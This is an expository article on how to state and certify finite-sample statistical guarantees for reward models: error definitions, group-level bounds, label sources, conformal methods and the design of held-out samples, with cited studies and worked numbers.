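# Finite-Sample Statistical Guarantees for Reward Models

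## Reward models and what a finite-sample guarantee is

A reward model is a machine learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, meant to predict how people would judge the response. Developers of language models use reward models because human judgement is slow and expensive. People can compare thousands of responses, but they cannot read every response that a training run generates. Errors in the score carry over into whatever developers build with it. A statistical guarantee gives an upper bound on how frequent or how large those errors can be, based on human labels that were not used to build the model.

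### Training on preference pairs

The usual training data are preference pairs. A language model writes two responses to one prompt, and a person marks the better one. In the standard recipe, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) set out in *Direct Preference Optimization*, developers start from a language model that they have already fine-tuned on good examples. They add a layer that outputs a single number and adjust the network until preferred responses tend to score higher. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, connects scores to choices. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is

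P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

A one-point lead corresponds to a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a two-point lead to 88%. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over the data, where y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, notes that this is ordinary logistic regression on score differences.

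The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both leaves the preference probability unchanged. The same is true of adding any function of the prompt. Preference data therefore determine scores only relative to other responses to the same prompt, and a response that scores 5 on a medical question need not be better than one that scores 3 on a cooking question. A guarantee that the reward model ranks the preferred response in a pair first is meaningful without a zero point, but a guarantee that a score is within half a point of the true reward requires fixing one for each prompt.

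The formula is also an assumption about how people choose, and it can be false. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no assignment of scores reproduces their choices. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that training in such cases recovers the Bradley–Terry model closest to the real choice probabilities, with more weight on the comparisons that occur more often in the data. Counting a reward model's mistakes does not depend on this assumption, because it requires only the human label and the two scores.

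Reward models have two main uses. In policy training, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts a language model, called the policy, to raise its average score, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. In selection, the policy writes n responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, which is called best-of-n. Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt doesn't change the best policy or the winner among n responses, so both uses depend on comparisons between responses to the same prompt. Both also favour responses that the reward model overrates. According to *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares ways to quantify uncertainty in reward models, the standard pipeline produces a score with no indication of how far to trust it.

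### From a benchmark score to a guarantee

Developers usually summarise a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark, the share of test cases in which the preferred response gets the highest score. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,865 prompts in six domains, most with one correct response and three wrong ones. The best model it tested scored 84.1 overall but 66.3 on precise instruction following, a domain with 160 prompts. Another 160 prompts of the same kind would have given a different figure. If the 160 were independent draws from a larger population, a standard 95% interval for the model's accuracy on that population would run from about 59% to 73%.

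Malik and colleagues started with about 3,000 prompts and cut them down by hand and by filter, which made the test better but left a set that is not a random sample from any population. The overall score is an unweighted average of the six domains, so it describes a population in which a domain with 102 prompts counts as much as one with 495. *CELEUS* (2026), which presents a method for evaluating language models with fewer labels, correctly states that a bound on the average over a fixed pool of test cases holds for that pool. The bound extends to a wider population only if the pool consists of independent draws from that population and the developer fixed the model before drawing the pool.

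A guarantee requires three things that the benchmark figure leaves out. The first is a population, such as all response pairs that a given policy writes to German-language prompts in a given month. The second is a sampling assumption that connects the labelled cases to that population. The third is an error level α, the largest error the guarantee permits. Many guarantees also include a failure probability δ, the chance that the labelled sample was so unrepresentative that the stated limit is wrong.

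The loss is the error on one case. For a preference pair, it can be 1 if the reward model ranks the pair the wrong way round and 0 otherwise. The risk is the average loss over the population, which for this 0-or-1 loss is the error rate. Some methods output a set of possible labels or an interval instead of a single answer. Their coverage is the probability that the set or interval contains the true label. If each miss counts as a loss of 1, the risk is one minus the coverage. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) uses this relationship to extend a method for controlling coverage to other bounded losses, such as the share of correct labels that a prediction leaves out.

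A group is a specified part of the population, such as a language, a topic or a type of user. A good average over the population can hide complete failure on one group. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a doctor whose predictions have 95% coverage over all patients but are never right for patients under 25, which is possible if those patients make up no more than 5% of the total. Similarly, a reward model could misrank every Welsh pair in a population that is 4% Welsh and still reach 96% accuracy.

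Exchangeability is the weakest sampling assumption in common use. Cases are exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same under any reordering, so that someone who saw the values without their order could not guess which came last. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite pool, even though each draw affects the next. For preference data, *LatentCP-DPO* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) requires the labelled pairs and the future pair to be exchangeable together, given the data used to build the scoring function. The condition fails if the labelled responses come from last year's policy and the next one comes from this year's, because its style reveals that it is the new one.

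A guarantee that rests on the sampling assumption alone is distribution-free, meaning it holds for any distribution of prompts, responses and labels. It also holds when the reward model is bad, though the error bound will then be high or the interval too wide to be useful.

### Marginal and high-probability guarantees

An evaluator can use a held-out sample D, called a calibration sample, to set the width of an interval or a threshold on the score, and then keep that setting fixed. The resulting risk, R(D), depends on which sample the evaluator drew. The two kinds of guarantee in use constrain R(D) differently.

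| | Marginal guarantee | High-probability guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | E[R(D)] ≤ α | P(R(D) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ |
| In words | Averaged over possible samples, the risk is at most α | At most a share δ of possible samples leave the risk above α |
| Usual sampling assumption | Exchangeable cases | Independent draws from one distribution |

Suppose people rate responses on a continuous scale and a reward model predicts the ratings. An evaluator measures the gap between prediction and rating on nine held-out responses, then reports every later score plus or minus the largest gap. A tenth response's rating falls outside its interval only if its gap is larger than the other nine. If the ten gaps are exchangeable and have no ties, the probability of this is exactly one in ten, so the marginal guarantee holds at α = 0.1.

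But if the nine calibration responses happen to be easy, the interval will be narrow and will miss far more than a tenth of future ratings. When the draws are independent, an exact formula gives the probability of this happening. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) derive it in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, a textbook on the family of methods that set prediction intervals from errors on a calibration sample. In this example, the coverage after calibration follows a Beta(9, 1) distribution, so it falls below a level t with probability t⁹. Since 0.9⁹ is about 0.39, about 39% of calibration samples give an interval that misses more than 10% of future ratings. About 13% give one that misses more than 20%. The average coverage is still 90% because other samples give intervals that are wider than necessary.

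The evaluator can get a high-probability guarantee by keeping the same rule and labeling more responses. With the largest of n gaps, the chance that coverage falls below 90% is 0.9ⁿ, which first drops under 10% at n = 22. Twenty-two responses therefore give α = 0.1 with δ = 0.1, but the interval is wider. The difference between this guarantee and one that holds on average shrinks as the sample grows. If the evaluator calibrates for 90% coverage on average, the standard deviation of the actual coverage is about nine percentage points with 9 responses and just under one point with 999.

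For reward models, the high-probability form is usually more important. A developer tends to calibrate once and apply the result to a very large number of responses, so an unrepresentative calibration sample affects all of them. The marginal form suits someone who recalibrates often, because the differences between samples average out. A high-probability guarantee also implies a marginal one at a slightly worse level. If the risk exceeds α only with probability δ, and no loss is larger than 1, the average risk is at most α + δ. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) gives a high-probability guarantee for a language model that judges pairs of responses. It uses independent pairs with human labels to compute an upper bound on the model's error rate among judgements above a confidence threshold, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ.

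The stronger guarantee also needs the stronger assumption in the table. Suppose we draw 999 responses at random from a fixed pool of 1,000 rated responses, calibrate on them, and predict the rating of the one left over. The 1,000 cases are exchangeable, so an interval with α = 0.1 covers the last one 90% of the time. But the 999 determine which response is left, so once they are known, the interval is either certain to cover it or certain to miss it. The chance of a miss is still 10% with a pool of a million. If the draws are independent, a larger calibration sample brings the risk closer to its target.

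### Finite-sample and asymptotic results

A finite-sample guarantee holds at the sample size the evaluator has. An asymptotic guarantee holds in the limit as the sample grows to infinity, and at any given size the true error probability may differ from the stated one by an unknown amount. The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of an average, is asymptotic because it treats the average as normally distributed. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested this interval on simulated benchmarks with known true accuracies. At 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. When a model gets every question right, the interval has zero width.

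The Clopper–Pearson interval is computed directly from the binomial distribution and has at least its stated coverage at every sample size. Because it tends to be wider than necessary, Bowyer and colleagues recommend narrower intervals whose coverage is approximately right. Those are reasonable for error bars on a chart, but someone who has to defend the stated error probability needs the guarantee, even though the interval is wider. Approximate methods can also fail at larger sample sizes. In the simulations of *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026), an asymptotic confidence region exceeded its permitted error rate in four settings with a sample size of 512, while none of the regions with finite-sample calibration did so in any setting.

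Some papers call results "finite-sample" when they do not deserve the name. *Quantile-Free Uncertainty Quantification in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) has a section headed "finite-sample coverage", but it gives only a rate, an error of order 1/√N, under a condition that holds only approximately. A reader cannot compute from this the coverage that 500 cases guarantee. The theorem called "finite-sample coverage" in *Conformal prediction for censored life history data* (2026) is more careful, but its bound includes the errors of two fitted models. Users do not know how large these errors are, and the bound reaches the target level only as the errors approach zero.

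*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) gives confidence intervals for reward scores and states that they are asymptotic. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves two theorems about intervals around a predicted reward. The first guarantees marginal coverage at any sample size. The second guarantees coverage for each individual prompt and response, but only in the limit and only if the model's estimates converge to the true distribution of rewards. The introduction calls the second result a conditional coverage guarantee without that qualification, and the paper relies on this result to treat an interval's width as a measure of how reliable an individual score is.

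A result can also hold at every sample size and still depend on an assumption about how people choose. Liu and colleagues bound the chance that an uncertainty set misses the hidden relative rewards behind people's preferences. They use the Bradley–Terry model to link these rewards to the labels. If the model is exactly right, the chance of a miss is at most α. Otherwise the bound becomes α(1 + Δ/γ), where γ is a smaller error level chosen in advance and Δ is the average distance between the true choice probabilities and the model's. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, an average discrepancy of five percentage points doubles the bound to 0.2, and collecting more data does not lower it.

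To get a guarantee that accounts for these distinctions, an evaluator has to start by specifying which error the claim covers, in which group, and whose label the error is measured against. The evaluator then draws a held-out sample that fits the claim and computes a bound from it, first for one group and then for several at once. The next step is to check whether the bound still applies after a policy has trained against the reward model or best-of-n has selected the highest-scoring responses. The last step is to consider deployment, where the prompts, users and policy can all differ from the population that the evaluator sampled.

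## Stating the claim: the error, the group and the label

The claim that a reward model treats groups well is too vague to test, because it leaves open what counts as an error, who belongs to a group and whose judgement is correct. A claim that an evaluator can certify has the form

R_g = E[ℓ | the case belongs to group g] ≤ α,

where ℓ is the loss on one case and R_g is the risk in group g. For example: when a named policy writes two responses to a prompt in Welsh, the reward model ranks them against the majority vote of three Welsh-speaking annotators on at most 15% of pairs. An evaluator can check that statement with a held-out sample. The same reward model may satisfy it and fail a version with a different loss, group or kind of label, so the evaluator has to make these choices before looking at the data.

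### What counts as an error

For preference pairs, the natural loss counts misrankings:

ℓ = 1 if r(x, y⁺) ≤ r(x, y⁻), and 0 otherwise.

Ties count as errors here, so a reward model that gives every response the same score fails. This loss suits best-of-n, but it doesn't measure how bad each mistake is. Preferring a response with a dangerous drug dose counts the same as preferring one with a clumsy sentence. The loss also doesn't depend on the margin between scores, although policy training pushes harder towards a response that leads by five points than towards one that leads by 0.01.

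Developers also use reward models as filters that accept any response scoring at least t. If z is 1 when people judge the response acceptable and 0 when they do not, the loss for a false acceptance is

ℓ = 1 if r(x, y) ≥ t and z = 0, and 0 otherwise.

Its average is the share of all responses that are both unacceptable and accepted. Suppose a filter accepts 100 of 1,000 responses, and 20 of the accepted ones are unacceptable. The risk is 2%, but 20% of what users see is unacceptable. The second figure is P(z = 0 | r(x, y) ≥ t), and a claim should state which of the two it limits. Neither figure includes the good responses that the filter rejects. A filter could meet a strict 2% limit for speakers of a minority dialect by rejecting nearly everything written for them.

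When people give ratings, such as 1 to 5, the evaluator can convert scores to the same scale and use the absolute error against the rating s:

ℓ = |r(x, y) − s|.

Most finite-sample bounds on an average need a known maximum, and clipping the scores to the range 1 to 5 keeps the absolute error at or below 4. Absolute error treats overrating and underrating alike, but overrated responses do more harm in training and selection. A developer therefore often cares more about max(r(x, y) − s, 0), which counts only overrating. Small errors can still put responses in the wrong order. If two responses have ratings of 3.2 and 3.0 and the reward model scores them 3.0 and 3.2, each error is only 0.2 but the ranking is wrong.

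The last loss needs no human rating. The evaluator takes two versions of a prompt, x and x′, that differ only in a demographic cue, such as "male patient" and "female patient", and scores one response under both:

ℓ = |r(x, y) − r(x′, y)|.

A reward model that scores everything zero does perfectly on this test, so the test can only supplement a measure of accuracy. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, ran it on Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an openly available reward model. They sampled 16 responses per prompt and kept those with no demographic wording to swap, so that the response text was identical under both versions of the prompt. The same response scored 0.243 higher on average when the prompt described a white person instead of a Black person, and 0.236 higher for a man than for a woman. The average absolute change was about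 twice as large, at 0.508 for race and 0.437 for gender. Many scores moved the other way, so the signed averages understate the sensitivity by about half.

Part of this shift has no effect on training, because Demir and colleagues estimate that about 0.24 is a constant that white and male prompts add to every response. The rest does have an effect. Responses gained a further 0.09 (race) or 0.15 (gender) under the prompt they were written for, which rewards a policy for tailoring its answers to the group. A loss with two responses isolates this second effect:

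ℓ = |[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)] − [r(x′, y₁) − r(x′, y₂)]|.

The constant matters when a developer applies one fixed cut-off to all prompts, because it can push a response above the cut-off for one group and not for the other. The single-response loss is the right one in that case.

Both versions need a population of prompts in which the cue should make no difference. Demir and colleagues built 2,582 prompt pairs. A language model, following a policy that domain experts helped to write, classed 1,737 as requiring the same answer, 379 as requiring different answers and 466 as allowing either. Demir and colleagues acknowledge that these classes involve contestable value judgements, and a bound on score changes depends on those judgements as much as on the sample.

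### Groups of people, topics and responses

A group can be defined by who wrote the prompt, who judged the responses, the topic, or which model wrote the responses. "At most 10% errors for Spanish speakers" could refer to prompts in Spanish or to labels from Spanish-speaking annotators, and the two claims need different samples. User attributes are often missing, so developers infer them with a classifier. The guarantee then covers the prompts the classifier assigned to the group, including those it misclassified. Grouping by the model that wrote the responses is useful because a reward model can do well on one model's response pairs and badly on another's.

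When the groups consist of annotators, the correct answer can depend on the group. Suppose two groups judge the same pairs and disagree on 30% of them. The reward model is wrong for one group on each of those pairs, so the two error rates add up to at least 30%, and at least one of them is 15% or more. No reward model can therefore meet a guarantee of at most 10% error for both groups unless it takes the group as an input.

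The evaluator also has to record who gave each label. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of preference learning, reports a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices alone cannot identify hidden types of annotator. Identifying them requires rankings of three or more responses.

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, studied whose opinions reward models match. The study took seven open reward models with high benchmark scores and gave them multiple-choice questions, including 493 from OpinionQA, a dataset built from Pew surveys of Americans that covers 60 demographic groups. The reward model scored each possible answer as if it were a response. A softmax function then turned the scores into a distribution over answers, D_M(q), for comparison with the distribution of a group's real answers, D_G(q). The alignment between them is

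A = average over questions q of [1 − dist(D_M(q), D_G(q)) / dist_max],

so 1 is a perfect match. For answers on an ordered scale, the distance measures how much probability has to move and how far along the scale.

Overall alignment with people depended mostly on the model. On PRISM, a dataset of feedback that people gave in conversations with language models, alignment with all respondents ranged from 0.732 to 0.930. But the ranking of groups by alignment tended to be similar across the seven models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on OpinionQA. The rankings were most similar for income groups (0.91) and almost unrelated for US citizenship (0.05). The best match was with people from the American South with lower levels of formal education. Elle also added a description of the target group to the prompt, but this had small effects and usually did not improve the match with that group.

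Most of the data come from the third quarter of 2024, so the order may be different for current reward models. The alignment levels also depend on the scale of a model's scores, because doubling every score sharpens the softmax distribution without changing any ranking. Some of the difference between models may therefore reflect scale rather than which answers they favor. The consistent ordering of groups is good evidence that errors fall unevenly across them, but it does not bound the error for any one group. A certifiable version of the claim would use a loss on single cases, such as whether the reward model scores the answer that a group member chose below another answer.

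Groups that are too broad can hide errors in opposite directions. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested leading open reward models and found that they avoid racial and religious stereotypes but prefer gender and occupational ones. The two tendencies partly cancel in an aggregate score. A model's rank on standard benchmarks did not predict its gender or occupational bias.

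### A limit for each group or a limit on the gap

An evaluator can limit the risk in each group or the difference between groups:

R_g ≤ α for every group g, or |R_g − R_h| ≤ τ for every two groups g and h.

If every group's risk is at most α, the gap between any two groups is also at most α, since no risk is negative. A limit on the gap, however, does not limit the risks themselves. A reward model that ranks pairs by coin flip has no gap and a 50% error rate for every group, and a developer can close a gap by making the model worse for the group it serves best. Risks of 1% and 9% both satisfy a 10% limit, even though one group's error rate is nine times the other's. A claim of equal treatment therefore needs a limit on the gap as well as on each group's risk. The gap is harder to certify because it requires an upper limit on one group's risk and a lower limit on the other's.

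*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) defines fairness entirely by differences between groups. Each preference pair has a sensitive attribute S, such as gender, which should not affect the result, and an unrestricted attribute U, such as age, which may. Let p be the probability that the reward model assigns, through the Bradley–Terry formula, to the response that people preferred. Each of the paper's fairness definitions limits the largest difference in average p between groups.

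| Definition | Pairs over which p is averaged |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | All pairs in the group |
| Equalized odds | Pairs in the group that the reward model ranks correctly, and separately those it ranks incorrectly |
| Counterfactual fairness | Pairs in the group with the same value of U, separately for each value |

The third name, counterfactual fairness, can be misleading. It usually means comparing predictions for the same individual under different values of the protected attribute, and Demir and colleagues use it this way. The definition from Choi and colleagues compares different people who share a value of U, without changing anyone's attribute.

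None of the three limits the gap in error rates. Suppose p is 0.6 on every pair in one group, so the reward model ranks all of them correctly. In another group, p is 0.9 on 60% of pairs and 0.15 on the rest. Its average is also 0.6, so demographic parity holds exactly, but the model misranks 40% of that group's pairs. The violation measured with average probabilities therefore isn't always an upper bound on the violation measured with right and wrong rankings, although Choi and colleagues state that it is. Equalized odds has a similar weakness because it compares the model's confidence separately for pairs it ranked correctly and pairs it misranked.

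The choice of definition also affects what training achieves. Choi and colleagues add the chosen limit as a constraint when they train the reward model. In a test on census employment data, the demographic parity constraint cut the parity gap from 0.037 to 0.007, and accuracy rose slightly. The equalized odds gap fell only from 0.112 to 0.111. Their theoretical certificate bounds the population gap by its target plus some optimisation error and a term of order √(log(1/δ)/n_min), where n_min is the size of the smallest group. Quadrupling the smallest group halves that term, but adding data to larger groups does not reduce it. The certificate leaves the constants unspecified, so it gives a rate but not a number that an evaluator could publish.

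### Whose label the guarantee is about

A guarantee covers the reward model's error as measured against the labels in the dataset. Suppose 70% of the relevant people prefer response A to response B in every pair, and the reward model always ranks A first. Its error rate then depends on how the evaluator collects labels.

| Recorded label | Average loss | What a bound on it limits |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator, chosen at random | 30% | Disagreement with a random annotator |
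| Majority vote of three | 21.6% | Disagreement with a panel of three |
| Majority vote of a very large panel | Near 0% | Disagreement with the majority of the population |
| Distribution of votes | 30% | Average share of votes against the reward model's ranking |
| AI judge | Depends on the judge | Disagreement with that judge |

All of these figures are correct. With one annotator per pair, no ranking can have an error rate below 30% in this example, so a high error rate may reflect disagreement between people rather than a bad reward model. A majority vote removes that floor but also discards the minority's labels. If the 30% who prefer B all belong to one group, the vote overrules that group on nearly every pair, and the bound does not reflect this.

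Keeping the distribution of votes avoids this. The loss on a pair is then the share of votes against the reward model's ranking. It has the same average as the loss with one annotator but varies less from pair to pair. This requires several labels per pair.

AI judges are much cheaper than people, but a bound computed from their labels limits only disagreement with the judge. If the judge and human annotators disagree on a share ε of pairs, the error rate against people can differ from the error rate against the judge by as much as ε. For example, an 8% error rate against a judge that disagrees with people on 15% of pairs could be as high as 23% against people. Estimating ε requires human labels from the same population. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) also found that the language models it tested made significantly intransitive choices on every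 dataset, more than random noise around a single ranking can explain. No reward model can fully reproduce such choices.

A guarantee can fail when the evaluator calibrates on one kind of label but makes a claim about another. Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, show this for methods that output sets of labels with a chosen coverage. In the example above, a set containing only A always includes the winner of a large vote, but it includes a random annotator's choice only 70% of the time. Their case study was the classification of skin conditions, where dermatologists often disagree and more opinions would often not resolve the disagreement. They calibrated the sets for 72% coverage using voted labels, and coverage of the experts' own annotations fell short of that target by 10% on average.

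They solve this by drawing several labels for each calibration case from the distribution of expert opinions and calibrating on all of them. The resulting sets achieve the stated coverage rate for labels drawn from that distribution. Calibration cannot show whether the pooled opinions match the patient's actual condition, because nobody has observed the true labels.

*Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (2022) argues that calibrating on noisy labels usually gives more coverage of the clean labels than requested, apart from some adversarial cases. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) shows that the error can go in either direction, depending on how the noise arises. Random mistakes make the calibration labels harder to predict than the true ones, so the sets come out too large, while voting makes the labels easier to predict than individual judgements, so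 the sets come out too small. Preference data can have both problems at once, with careless clicks in some labels and disagreement hidden by voting in others.

### Whether a guarantee can cover the true reward

Some claims go beyond labels to the reward that supposedly lies behind people's choices, but it is unclear what that reward is when people differ. Suppose 60% of people slightly prefer A, 40% strongly prefer B, and everyone picks the response they value more. A wins most comparisons, but B may have the higher average value. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) cites a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues that covers this case. If preferences depend on something the reward model cannot observe, Bradley–Terry training on uniformly drawn pairs ranks responses by their average probability of winning rather than their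 expected value to people.

Reliably estimating the probability that a person prefers A to B in a particular pair is a more modest goal, but it also requires further assumptions. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) considers intervals that contain this kind of probability at least 90% of the time, whatever the distribution. If each pair appears only once in the data, the labels look the same whether people are evenly split on every pair or all agree on each one, with answers that follow no pattern across pairs. An interval that is valid in both cases has to allow for probabilities of 0 and 1 even when the true probability is 0.5.

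By Barber's formula, the average length of the interval is at least 0.9, out of a possible 1, if the true probability is 0.5 everywhere, and at least 0.83 if the split is 70/30 everywhere. More data does not help if cases never repeat. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021) shows that intervals can shrink only when the number of distinct cases is small compared with the square of the sample size. Open-ended prompts and responses rarely repeat, so an evaluator who wants to know how people split on a pair has to collect several labels for it.

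To cover a hidden quantity, a method has to assume something about how that quantity produces the labels. *Beyond Prediction* (Zheng, Zhou and Zhu, 2026) assumes that the formula linking the quantity to the labels is known and correct, and leaves the case of a wrong formula to future work. Liu and colleagues apply the method to preferences, and their bound of α(1 + Δ/γ) covers the case of a wrong formula.

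1. Train a scoring function on one part of the labelled data.
2. Use a separate calibration sample to build, for each new pair, a set of plausible answers ("A", "B" or both) that misses the actual answer with probability at most γ.
3. Consider every possible difference in reward between A and B. Keep those for which the Bradley–Terry model gives the set of answers a probability of at least 1 − γ/α.

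The differences that remain form the uncertainty set for the true difference. To see how often it misses, let V be the probability, according to the Bradley–Terry model with the true rewards, that the answer falls outside the set from step 2. If the model is exactly right, V averages at most γ. If it is wrong, V averages at most γ + Δ, where Δ for a pair is the average difference between the real choice probability and the model's. Step 3 discards the true difference only when V is larger than γ/α. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with average m exceeds c with probability at most m/c, so

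P(miss) ≤ (γ + Δ) / (γ/α) = α(1 + Δ/γ).

With α = 0.1, γ = 0.02 and Δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.1 × (1 + 2.5) = 0.35. At Δ = 0.18 the bound reaches 1, so it no longer guarantees anything.

A larger γ makes the bound less sensitive to Δ but the uncertainty set less informative. When step 2 leaves a single answer, the inferred reward difference in its favour is at least log((α − γ)/γ). The table converts this minimum to a preference probability for α = 0.1.

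| γ | Lowest preference probability a single answer implies | Bound on misses if Δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.163 |

At γ = 0.05 the set shows only which response is better, and at 0.08 not even that. When step 2 leaves both answers, the method rules out no reward difference, and even when it leaves one, there is no upper limit on how much better that response is. Both answers would often remain at γ = 0.02. In the main experiments by Liu and colleagues, the trained policies ranked about a third of pairs incorrectly. At that error rate, sets that miss at most 2% of answers must include both answers on at least 31% of pairs to cover enough of the pairs the policies get wrong.

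Nobody knows Δ, and it can be large when preferences form a cycle. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by 70% to 30%. If the data contain each comparison equally often, Bradley–Terry training gives all three responses the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair. With these rewards, Δ is 0.2, and the bound is useless for α = 0.1 and γ = 0.02.

Evaluators can look for such misfit. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) fits a Bradley–Terry model to part of the data and checks whether it predicts held-out comparisons worse than each pair's raw win rate does. This works when the same items are compared many times, as in a tournament between language models, but most pairs of responses occur only once. The check also can only signal misfit and can't provide the upper limit on Δ that the theorem needs. An evaluator who reports 90% coverage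 of the true reward is therefore assuming that Δ is zero.

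## Drawing the held-out sample so that the guarantee applies

A bound computed from held-out data applies to future cases only if the same process produces both. For preference data, that process includes the source of the prompts, the policy that generates the responses, the labelers and the rules they follow. If any of these changes, held-out and future cases are generally no longer exchangeable. In *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, Mouzouni (2026) names exchangeability as the one assumption behind a conformal guarantee. A badly drawn sample therefore invalidates the guarantee even for a good reward model.

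Suppose a developer wants to bound the misranking rate on Welsh prompts that users sent to a chatbot in March. The evaluator lists those prompts and draws a random sample from the list. The deployed policy writes two responses to each sampled prompt, using the system prompt and sampling temperature that users get. The evaluator then assigns each pair to a random member of a pool of Welsh speakers, who all follow the same instructions. The bound covers March, and applying it to April requires assuming that nothing relevant changed. Liu and colleagues, in defining pairwise feedback for LatentCP-DPO, also fix the order of the two responses before anyone states a preference. If a dataset always stores the winner first, any model that reads both responses together can identify the winner by its position.

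Setting aside part of the training data is easier but usually samples the wrong population. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes a training set of 81,973 preference pairs, 59,539 (73%) of them labeled by another reward model, ArmoRM. Each ArmoRM-labeled pair consists of the highest- and lowest-scoring of five responses to a prompt. A random tenth of the dataset would be exchangeable with the rest, but a low error rate on it would mostly show agreement with ArmoRM on pairs with an unusually large gap in score.

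### Why a benchmark is rarely a sample

Although about 70% of its prompts come from real conversations, RewardBench 2 is not a random sample from any population, partly because of how Malik and colleagues built its domains. For the factuality domain, they instructed models to insert subtle errors into some responses and kept a label only if two AI judges agreed on it. They kept a mathematics prompt only if the models had produced one correct and three incorrect responses, which excludes prompts that every model gets right. The first *RewardBench* (2024) had a similar limitation, since most of its pairs were constructed semi-automatically rather than drawn from human preferences.

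A bound can still be computed from such data. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) gave AI judges two identical copies of a response and counted how often they preferred one. They used 102 RewardBench 2 prompts, 17 from each domain. One judge had no false preferences in 102 trials, which gives an exact one-sided 95% upper bound of 2.9% on its false-preference rate. Usami and colleagues say this bound assumes that the items are independent and have the same error probability. They chose the items without looking at the outcomes, but they note that this does not make the items a sample from a deployment population.

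The mix of domains can also determine whether a model passes. In a larger test on 485 prompts, a judge met the overall thresholds but picked the correct response on only 58 of 154 instruction-following prompts under a strict grading prompt. A developer whose users mostly send detailed instructions would learn little from the overall result.

### Several pairs from one prompt

Preference datasets often contain many pairs per prompt. Ranking six responses to one prompt, for example, yields 15 pairs. If a reward model does badly on a prompt, it tends to misrank several of its pairs, so the losses are correlated. Let ρ be the correlation between the losses on two pairs from the same prompt, and σ² the variance of a single loss. With K prompts and m pairs for each,

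Var(average loss) = (σ² / Km) × [1 + ρ(m − 1)].

The factor in square brackets is the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, takes from Kish's work on survey sampling. For 2,000 pairs from 250 prompts, m is 8, and a correlation of 0.2 gives a design effect of 1 + 0.2 × 7 = 2.4. The sample therefore carries about as much information as 833 independent pairs (2,000 / 2.4), and its standard error is 55% larger than that of 2,000 independent pairs.

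Clustered errors concentrate in a few prompts. If the error rate is 15% and errors are independent, the reward model should rank all eight pairs correctly on about 27% of prompts. If it does so on half of them, the errors are clustered.

Entering 833 into a binomial formula gives only an approximate bound, because the evaluator has to estimate ρ and the number of errors among correlated pairs doesn't follow a binomial distribution with 833 trials. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate the dependence within each cluster directly from the data. These are also only asymptotically valid, and Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals based on them fail in small samples. *GYROval* cites a standard minimum of about 50 clusters, because with fewer the estimates tend to be too small. A sample with 20 Welsh prompts is well below that, even if it contains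 hundreds of pairs.

Two simple changes keep a finite-sample bound:

- **One pair per prompt.** The evaluator picks a pair at random from each prompt. This leaves 250 independent losses of 0 or 1, and the exact binomial bound applies.
- **The average per prompt.** The evaluator averages the eight losses for each prompt. This leaves 250 independent numbers between 0 and 1, and any finite-sample bound for the mean of bounded variables applies.

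Averaging uses all the labels. In the example, the variance of a prompt's average is 2.4 / 8 = 0.3 times that of a single pair. The smaller variance gives a tighter limit only if the bound uses it, and some bounds do not. Both methods give every prompt equal weight, whereas pooling all pairs gives more weight to prompts with more pairs. If prompts have different numbers of pairs, equal weighting and pooling estimate different risks, and the claim should specify which one it covers.

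The right unit depends on how the evaluator drew the data. If the evaluator draws users at random and takes ten prompts from each, the user is the unit. In a test where each question is translated into many languages, the original question is the unit for any claim that pools the languages.

### Few annotators with many labels each

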